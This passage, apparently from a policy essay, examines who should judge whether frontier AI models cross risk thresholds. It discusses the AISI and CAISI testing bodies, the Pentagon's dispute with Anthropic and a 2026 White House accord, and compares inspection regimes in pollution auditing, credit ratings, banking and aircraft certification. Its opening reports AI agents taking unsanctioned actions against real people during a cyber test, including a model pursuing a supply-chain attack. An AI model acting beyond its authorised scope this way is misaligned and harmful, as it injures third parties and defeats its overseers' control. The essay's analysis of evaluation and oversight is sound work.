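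AISI also had to investigate itself in 2026, after AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It then examined why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. A tester in this position has a reason to blame the model more than its own precautions. AISI did not blame only the model, since its published account of the incident also described changes to its own security, including the work still to do.

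#### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In December 2026 AISI supported the most severe rating a company had given its own models for hacking. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and it tested whether models could break in without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier networks had a weakness for the models to find, but AISI planted none in this one.

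| Model | OpenAI's rating for hacking | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical. The test separated the models exactly at OpenAI's threshold, which is good evidence that the threshold corresponds to a real difference in ability. The evidence that the models meet the full definition of Critical is weaker. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so it can't show that a model could break into many real systems, which is one route to Critical. It comes closer to testing the other route, new kinds of attack on a hardened target, but the network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access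 at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

The result is only modest evidence of AISI's independence, because OpenAI had already announced both ratings, GPT-6 Astra's three months earlier, and agreeing with OpenAI put no partnership at risk. AISI would show more independence by contradicting a company that said its model had not crossed a threshold. A severe verdict also helps the NCSC, which told organisations to reassess their defences. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that defends British networks and hacks foreign ones, so GCHQ has an interest in public concern about hacking and in the tools for it.

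The timing also limited what AISI's test could do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published the results on 1 December. OpenAI may have seen the results before the launch, but the public did not. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it says it expects to test other companies' models in future (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

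### CAISI and the duty to promote American AI

CAISI, the American testing body, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped "Safety" from its name. He said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. The Commerce Department also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore has to both judge American models and help them succeed, and it answers to a department whose main job is to help American business.

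CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), depends on agreements with AI companies for access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release. In that announcement, CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's scientists may well measure rigorously, but political priorities have shaped the terms on which they work.

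In November and December 2024, before the American institute was renamed CAISI, it and its British counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known public evaluations since then concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and Lutnick used the finding to warn against relying on foreign AI. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

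These findings may all be correct. AISI took part in the Kimi test, which makes that test harder to dismiss as American salesmanship. In a separate comparison, AISI found that leading open models, including one from DeepSeek, were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI would have been unlikely to publish that result if it existed to flatter American companies.

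Selective publication can mislead even when each result is accurate. If CAISI reports flaws in Chinese models publicly and flaws in American models privately, readers will think the American models are safer than they are. Private reports give companies time to fix flaws, but the public cannot tell whether CAISI found no flaws in an American model or found some and did not publish them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

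The American government has also used a risk label against Anthropic, whose safety rules it disliked. The dispute was about terms of use, not capability thresholds. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also issued an order that would bar military contractors, and the firms they work with, from doing any business with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that the designation relied on a legal power the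 government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic could have survived losing its $200 million Pentagon contract, which was worth little more than one day of its third-quarter revenue. The order to contractors threatened it much more, because Amazon and Google work for the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with computing power.

While the case was under way, a California judge temporarily blocked the government's action in March, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious" (Semafor, *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to pause a Pentagon designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

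On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Washington Technology, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the supply chain risk designation, which did not fit a "genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

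A week later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic was fighting a second designation, under a different law, in the Washington court, so Michael was not necessarily defying the judge.

Hegseth wrote that soldiers should not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", and many people would agree that elected governments should decide how an army fights. That is a serious argument for buying from someone else, which the March ruling left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not justify calling a supplier a security risk.

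A supply-chain designation is an official finding that a company is dangerous, and in this case a judge concluded that the government had made one to punish a critic. A government willing to do that could misuse capability thresholds too. Suppose a company decides that its model has crossed a threshold for hacking, and the safeguards would limit what military customers can do with it. If the company fears a designation, it may exempt the military or instead find that the model falls just short of the threshold, without the government having to order anyone to change a test result.

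### The White House Accord and the task force

The Trump administration has mostly left the judging to the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

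1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

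Under the accord, the evaluator checks the company's controls. The company can still decide for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and an evaluator could truthfully report that the controls work without testing that decision. The accord creates no new legal duties, though it acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into laws or regulations.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei also signed the accord but called it only "a start".

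Curi had reported earlier that month that some White House officials thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. The accord does little to address that concern, because it names no evaluator and lets the companies choose their own. A White House official also told Curi that companies which thought the situation was dire had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". That is true, but the official assumed that competition would let them.

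Trump's statements changed several times that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

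Some of these positions are compatible, since a president can accept light guardrails and oppose heavy ones. Trump may also have learned from the hacking incidents that several AI companies disclosed in the summer. But an official applying a threshold that autumn would have struggled to tell which verdict the president wanted, and would have had reason to care. Clayton's appointment puts the task force under someone who already oversees the intelligence agencies. Those agencies know a lot about foreign threats and hacking, but they also use hacking tools and publish little of what they find.

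### The case for the state as judge

The best argument for a public judge is that a government can compel access. The European Commission has had that power over general-purpose models since August 2026. AISI and CAISI lack it and work by invitation, so their record so far is little evidence of how a public body would work if it could compel access. Such a body could demand the internal models and training records that companies now share selectively. It would also have less reason to go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

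According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Anthropic itself proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Anthropic published its proposal during its dispute with the Pentagon, one of its customers, so it presumably thought that a specialist agency could be kept independent of the Pentagon, or that the courts would restrain both.

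The courts restrained the Pentagon, though it took six months. Judge Lin explained the government's error in a 59-page public decision. Outsiders have no comparable way to make a company justify a determination it reached on its own. Voters offer much weaker protection than courts, because elections are decided on many issues at once and few voters could judge a government's handling of a classified threshold.

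Critics of public bodies have two main objections. The first is that governments favour their own companies, and CAISI's mission and Trump's remarks about China are good evidence of this. The second is capture, in which an agency comes to see things as the industry does. AISI recruits from AI companies for the same reason METR does, and the official who spoke to Curi thought the companies had the most expertise. Outsiders would find capture hard to detect, because an agency that shared a company's view of ambiguous evidence would sincerely agree with the company's verdicts.

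Both objections apply more to some public bodies than to others. An American agency that must promote American AI has a bigger conflict over OpenAI's models than a British agency does, and either could judge a Chinese model harshly. A scientist who runs tests on a civil service salary faces different incentives from a minister who wants investment or a general who wants to use the model. AISI's published work in 2026 looks less self-interested than most company determinations, while the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic looks more self-interested than any company determination that outsiders have examined. Much therefore depends on which part of a government decides, and on whether testers can publish their findings without a minister's approval.

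Even a well-protected agency would be a weak sole judge. Participants in an August discussion of the summer's AI summits, held by Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed beyond the state institutes. Such evaluators would have different interests of their own, and a verdict is more convincing when people with opposing interests reach it separately. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical even though it stood to lose sales, and AISI, which had no sales at stake, agreed after testing the model on its own network.

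## Evidence from industries where the inspected party pays the inspector

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had already rated it, which gave the public a second measurement of the model. There are too few second measurements in AI to show how much an evaluator's stake in the verdict distorts it. In other industries, inspectors have graded thousands of factories, bonds and banks, and researchers have been able to check many of those grades.

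### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to hire and pay an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a different arrangement.

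They also checked how honestly the ordinary auditors reported pollution. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of plants and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The table gives the results for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) at plants that still hired their own auditors.

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
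| Just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the repeat checks did not. Both would have bunched there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit where most plants could meet it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably did not take all the samples.

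The auditors did this even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Rotation and the threat of losing a licence achieved little while plants chose their auditors and almost nobody checked the readings.

The experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
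- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- The colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

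Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the reform than at plants that hired them directly. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved, rather than only replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings at plants under the reform fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

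Pollution also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because an honest report could shut them down. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

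Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some weaker evidence about the individual changes.

| Part of the reform | What it prevents | Evidence that it worked by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor | None |
| Flat fee from a pool | Payment for a good result, and fees too low to pay for measurements | None; extra income alone did not make firms honest, because the same firms still reported less pollution at their ordinary clients |
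| Repeat checks | Lies that nobody notices | Tentative: firms that had recently had a check reported more accurately at their ordinary clients |
| Pay for accuracy | Careless or slanted readings | Fairly good: reported pollution jumped when it began, interrupting a downward trend |

They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and auditors known for leniency would still win more clients if they were checked but not randomly assigned.

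Accenture and Apollo Research are in a similar position to the ordinary Gujarat auditors, because the companies they evaluate choose them and generally pay them. But they have more reputation to lose, because they publish under their own names for readers who follow the subject closely, while the Gujarat auditors sent their reports to a regulator that barely read them.

The repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, and tests of hacking can work in much the same way. But estimates of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 on the same data. A bonus for agreeing with a second team on such a question would reward evaluators for guessing that team's answer.

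Bunching is also hard to detect with so few companies. Anthropic's 2026 assessments included two figures of 1.97 against a limit of 2, one for help with biological weapons and one for the speed of research. Two results this close to a limit may well be chance, though they might look suspicious in light of the Gujarat results, which Duflo and colleagues based on 566 pairs of readings. METR also calculated the research figure itself, from Anthropic's private numbers.

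Finally, AI evaluators have no licence that can be revoked, and no regulator shuts a company down when an evaluator reports that its model has crossed a threshold. In Gujarat, plants that expected only mild penalties changed little when auditors reported more honestly.

### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Many funds may buy only bonds rated above a threshold called investment grade. Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging issuers, the borrowers who sell the bonds, in 1974, four years after its main rival, Moody's.

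Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used those four years as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, but only for bonds on which S&P had a stronger conflict of interest, because it could expect a higher fee or because the borrower was weaker.

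Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same two switches and found that the agencies began to predict defaults better and earlier, relative to agencies that investors paid. A borrower that pays for a rating may share more information with the agency, which may give the agency good reason to raise the grade. This could account for part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found, if weak borrowers had the most to explain. Together, the two studies suggest that charging issuers pushed ratings up, but they leave open whether investors were worse informed as a result.

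Other research makes the innocent explanation less likely for later ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a single agency, in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the more commercially oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency could have used its own staff's knowledge to rate the debt more accurately.

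Competition among rating agencies can make ratings less reliable, even though investors could ignore an agency that flattered its clients. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P. The two older agencies' ratings went up, moved less closely with the interest rates that investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default. An issuer that can choose among three agencies can more easily find a generous one.

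That result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) allowed for the possibility that Fitch had grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway, and found no significant link between its market share and higher ratings. For national government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained ground but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Competition among inspectors can't be relied on to make them stricter, and it may make them more lenient when the inspected party chooses the inspector.

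Going back to charging investors would not remove every conflict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that people who rate a company for an investor tend to favour ratings that suit the investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

Apollo's fees resemble payment by issuers, while METR's donations are closer to payment by the users of a rating. Donors who own Anthropic shares are in much the same position as investors who hope for a particular rating. Anthropic and OpenAI can each choose among several evaluators, as an issuer can choose among rating agencies. Access may have mattered for ratings, and METR's work suggests it can matter as much for AI evaluations. METR could correct Anthropic's claims about its training only because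 Anthropic answered METR's questions.

AI evaluators differ most from credit rating agencies in how easily their mistakes can be detected. Bonds default in large numbers, so anyone can eventually count a rating agency's mistakes. A model that has crossed a threshold may never cause visible harm, perhaps because of its safeguards, so an evaluator can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Rating agencies also have thousands of clients, so they risk less than AI evaluators do by offending one.

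### Bank examiners who work inside the bank

Anthropic has likened METR's six embedded staff to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. Critics have accused those examiners of getting too close to the bankers. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, commissioned a confidential study of its own failures before the financial crisis. The study found that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and believed a non-confrontational style got them better information, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump*.

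One supervisor at the New York Fed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior officials asked David Beim, the finance professor who wrote the study, to remove the remark, but he refused. This is testimony from people who were there, and their employer had no reason to want to look bad. But it can't show how common the problem was or whether examiners based elsewhere would have been tougher.

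Larger studies find that being close to a bank also helps examiners learn about it. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies (firms that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings, accounts and market prices, and these predictions explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They then looked at the cases where examiners departed from the prediction.

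Examiners departed more from the grade predicted by a bank's accounts when they visited the bank, by an extra 0.027 of a grade, or 12% of the average departure. Examiners based more than 50 miles away stayed closer to the predicted grade. Visits made the most difference at banks with no publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know least. This suggests that examiners learned something during visits that was not in the accounts, although the effect is small. The study compares visits with remote examinations, so it provides little evidence about examiners who sit in the same bank every day for years.

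The examiners sometimes used their discretion poorly. When they were more lenient than the model predicted, the bank tended to have more bad loans later, which suggests that they weren't being lenient because they knew the bank was safer than it looked. Examiners as a group were most lenient during the 2008 financial crisis, strictest in 2014 after new banking laws, and lenient again before several banks failed in 2023.

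Individual examiners also differ. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found that the examiner's identity helps predict a bank's rating even among banks in the same condition, and that these differences affect how much the bank lends. With only six METR staff inside Anthropic, one strict or trusting person could greatly affect a verdict, and outsiders would have no second team's verdict to compare it with.

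Regulators have disagreed about whether to move examiners out of the banks they examine. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked a group of current and former supervisors, most of them from Australia, Canada and Singapore, to review its work. The OCC's review (2013) recommended moving examiners into shared offices where practical, mainly so that teams could exchange information and specialists could cover several banks. The OCC later dropped the effort. Its head, Joseph Otting, called it impractical and said that rotating examiners between banks showed the agency was serious about preventing capture, according to Zacks' *OCC Stops Removal of In-House Examiners*.

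An easier safeguard is to keep records of how a judgment changed. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, recommended that teams at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, keep drafts of their main conclusions. By October 2022 the OCC had tightened its documentation rules. Such records let a later investigator see whether a manager softened an examiner's finding. None of the studies reviewed here measures whether the tighter rules made ratings more accurate.

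Even flawed inspection can be much better than none. In the 1980s a supervisory office for savings institutions lost most of its examiners when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* describes a study that linked the lapse in supervision to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

METR's staff resemble resident bank examiners in where they sit and what they can see, but they lack the examiners' authority. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can tell these staff to leave, and unlike a bank regulator, METR can't order the company to change. METR's staff therefore have more reason than bank examiners to keep relations friendly.

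### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank from 1996 to 2010. The schedule did not depend on the bank's health, so neither supervisor should have been more likely to examine it when it was weak.

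Federal and state examiners rated banks on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5, but federal examiners were much tougher and made 62% of the downgrades. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. AI thresholds that use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave at least as much room for discretion.

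Agarwal and colleagues looked for reasons for the gap and found that state examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. A typical rise in unemployment widened the gap by about half. State examiners also seemed to lack staff and money. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" in which officials go easy on banks that may later hire them. For AI, this is some reason to worry less about evaluators' future jobs and more about governments that want their own industry to do well. CAISI's duty to promote American AI gives it an interest much like a state supervisor's interest in local banks.

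A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it worse than state examiners had, even after allowing for its average past rating. This suggests that the tougher federal ratings were also more accurate. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, but this is weaker evidence than comparing ratings of the same bank, because states differ in many other ways.

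Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that having supervisors take turns diluted the stricter one's influence. Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors both oversaw these banks in every period. Under rotation, the banks got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Adding a second AI evaluator may likewise do little good if it replaces a tougher one half the time.

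Bank supervisors apply the same rules and can compel a bank to cooperate. AISI and CAISI choose their own tests and work by invitation, so their verdicts could differ because of their interests, their methods or what a company let each of them see. Even in banking, companies can sometimes choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator by changing its legal form, after its existing regulators had grown more critical of its lending.

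### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, had a duty to judge on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid their salaries. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

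The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's safety case depended on a threshold, because American rules do not allow a single fault to cause a "catastrophic" failure. Boeing put an unwanted activation of MCAS in a less serious category, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that at least four authorised representatives knew of this test and that none had told the FAA.

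Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if such training proved necessary. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure. These facts do not prove that pressure caused the mistake about MCAS, since engineers can sincerely expect too much of pilots.

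The FAA did not always do better when it made the decision itself. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. The FAA has also long relied on delegation, and flying became far safer during that time. The MAX is a single case with no comparison group, so it shows how delegation can fail but not how often it does.

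The authorised representatives resemble the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who interpret tests of their own company's models more than they resemble METR. Like those employees, the representatives made a technical judgment that could delay a valuable product, and they held evidence that outsiders had not seen. A plausible assumption about pilots' reactions kept the product below the threshold, much as an AI company's assumptions about how much a model helps a novice can.

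In some respects, employees at AI companies have weaker safeguards than Boeing's representatives did. The representatives worked to agreed categories of failure and had a legal duty to a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft. The errors also came to light within two years of the MAX entering service, and regulators grounded it worldwide. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

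In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but required it to approve each of these representatives and made it an offence for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with their work. These changes address how representatives are chosen and the pressure managers can put on them, but Boeing still pays the representatives who certify its aircraft.

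## Proposals to change who chooses and pays the evaluator

Like Boeing, AI companies choose and often pay the people who check their products. Reformers have proposed several ways to change this, and a hypothetical case helps to compare them.

Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once novices using a model are twice as successful at planning a dangerous task as novices with only the internet. The company measures a ratio of 1.9 and hires an evaluator to check. The evaluator gets 2.0, with a range of 1.7 to 2.3, so an impartial report would conclude that the model may well have crossed the threshold. But the evaluator's contract, worth $2 million a year, is up for renewal next month. Its managers think a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, a loss of $600,000 on average. Even without any threat from the company, they could bring their figure down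 to 1.9 by deciding that a few borderline answers deserved lower marks.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure rules require an evaluator to publish its ties to a company, and recusal rules keep people with strong ties off the work. Both are easy to adopt, and some evaluators already follow them. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, in December 2025. The evaluators therefore wrote these rules for themselves.

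The AEF-1 standard bars the company from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, says it asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. It says it chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, and that companies can ask it to remove confidential information but have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable.

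Bak-Coleman objects that the rule on control covers only the company under evaluation. OpenAI could control an evaluator that judges Anthropic without breaking this rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman also imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and gets a job offer from the company while he is evaluating it. The AEF-1 checklist has no specific question that would reveal any of these ties. If the man were honest, he would disclose them under the general duty to disclose, but a specific question is harder to overlook, and he would have to lie to conceal them.

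Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

In the invented case, readers would learn about the fee and perhaps the renewal, but still would not know whether to trust the 1.9 figure. Recusal would not help either, because losing the contract would hurt everyone at the evaluator.

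### Terms on payment, ownership and editorial control

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks for more than AEF-1 does. The signatories want companies to use several evaluators and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. They also want evaluators to have a direct line to the company's board and to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. More than 200 people have signed, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some other signatories run evaluation organisations that would get more work if companies agreed.

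*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auditing profession for AI. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for evaluators. The paper calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. It also proposes a supervisory body to certify auditors, inspect their work and withdraw the credentials of bad ones.

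Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo designed this approach for the risk that models secretly work against their developers, but it could also suit a capability threshold. The result would depend heavily on how the company worded its claim. In the invented case, "our best estimate is below 2" might pass a check that "we can rule out 2" would fail. Apollo's separate norms cover its own pay and ownership.

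The table compares these terms with those of SB 315, an Illinois law that requires audits from 2028.

| Terms | Payment | Ownership and other business | Editorial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Company may pay, but not for a particular result | Company must not control the evaluator | Evaluator chooses its methods |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Nothing that depends on the findings | Company must not own or govern the evaluator or be a significant business partner | Evaluator has full control; company gets limited time to request limited redactions |
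| Apollo Research's norms | Fair market price, whatever the result | No investment from companies it evaluates | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results |
| Brundage and colleagues | Must not depend on the result; alternatives to payment by the company needed urgently | Lead auditors hold no direct shares; no heavy dependence on one client | Auditor sets the measures; company may correct factual errors |
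| Illinois SB 315 | Company may pay, but not for a particular result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Auditor writes and signs the report; company redacts the public copy |

The letter's ban on other significant business would rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic. But the evaluator in the invented case satisfies all the bans on paying for a result, because it gets the same $2 million this year whatever it reports. It still fears losing next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying evaluators.

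### How far a verdict relies on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers could tell how thorough an audit was and how much it relied on the company's own statements.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a little internal information | Yes |
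| 2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training and test records, internal documents, staff from several teams | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect a company that is actively deceiving the auditor | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies. At level 1, the evaluator in the invented case could repeat the company's test but might not find out that the company had run it five times and reported the lowest score. At level 2, the evaluator could also check samples of the company's records and repeat some of its internal tests. Even then, they think the evaluator would be more likely to catch mistakes than fraud.

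These levels measure how deep an audit goes, not how independent the auditor is. Like a resident bank examiner, an auditor at the higher levels could get too close to the company.

### A pooled fund that assigns evaluators

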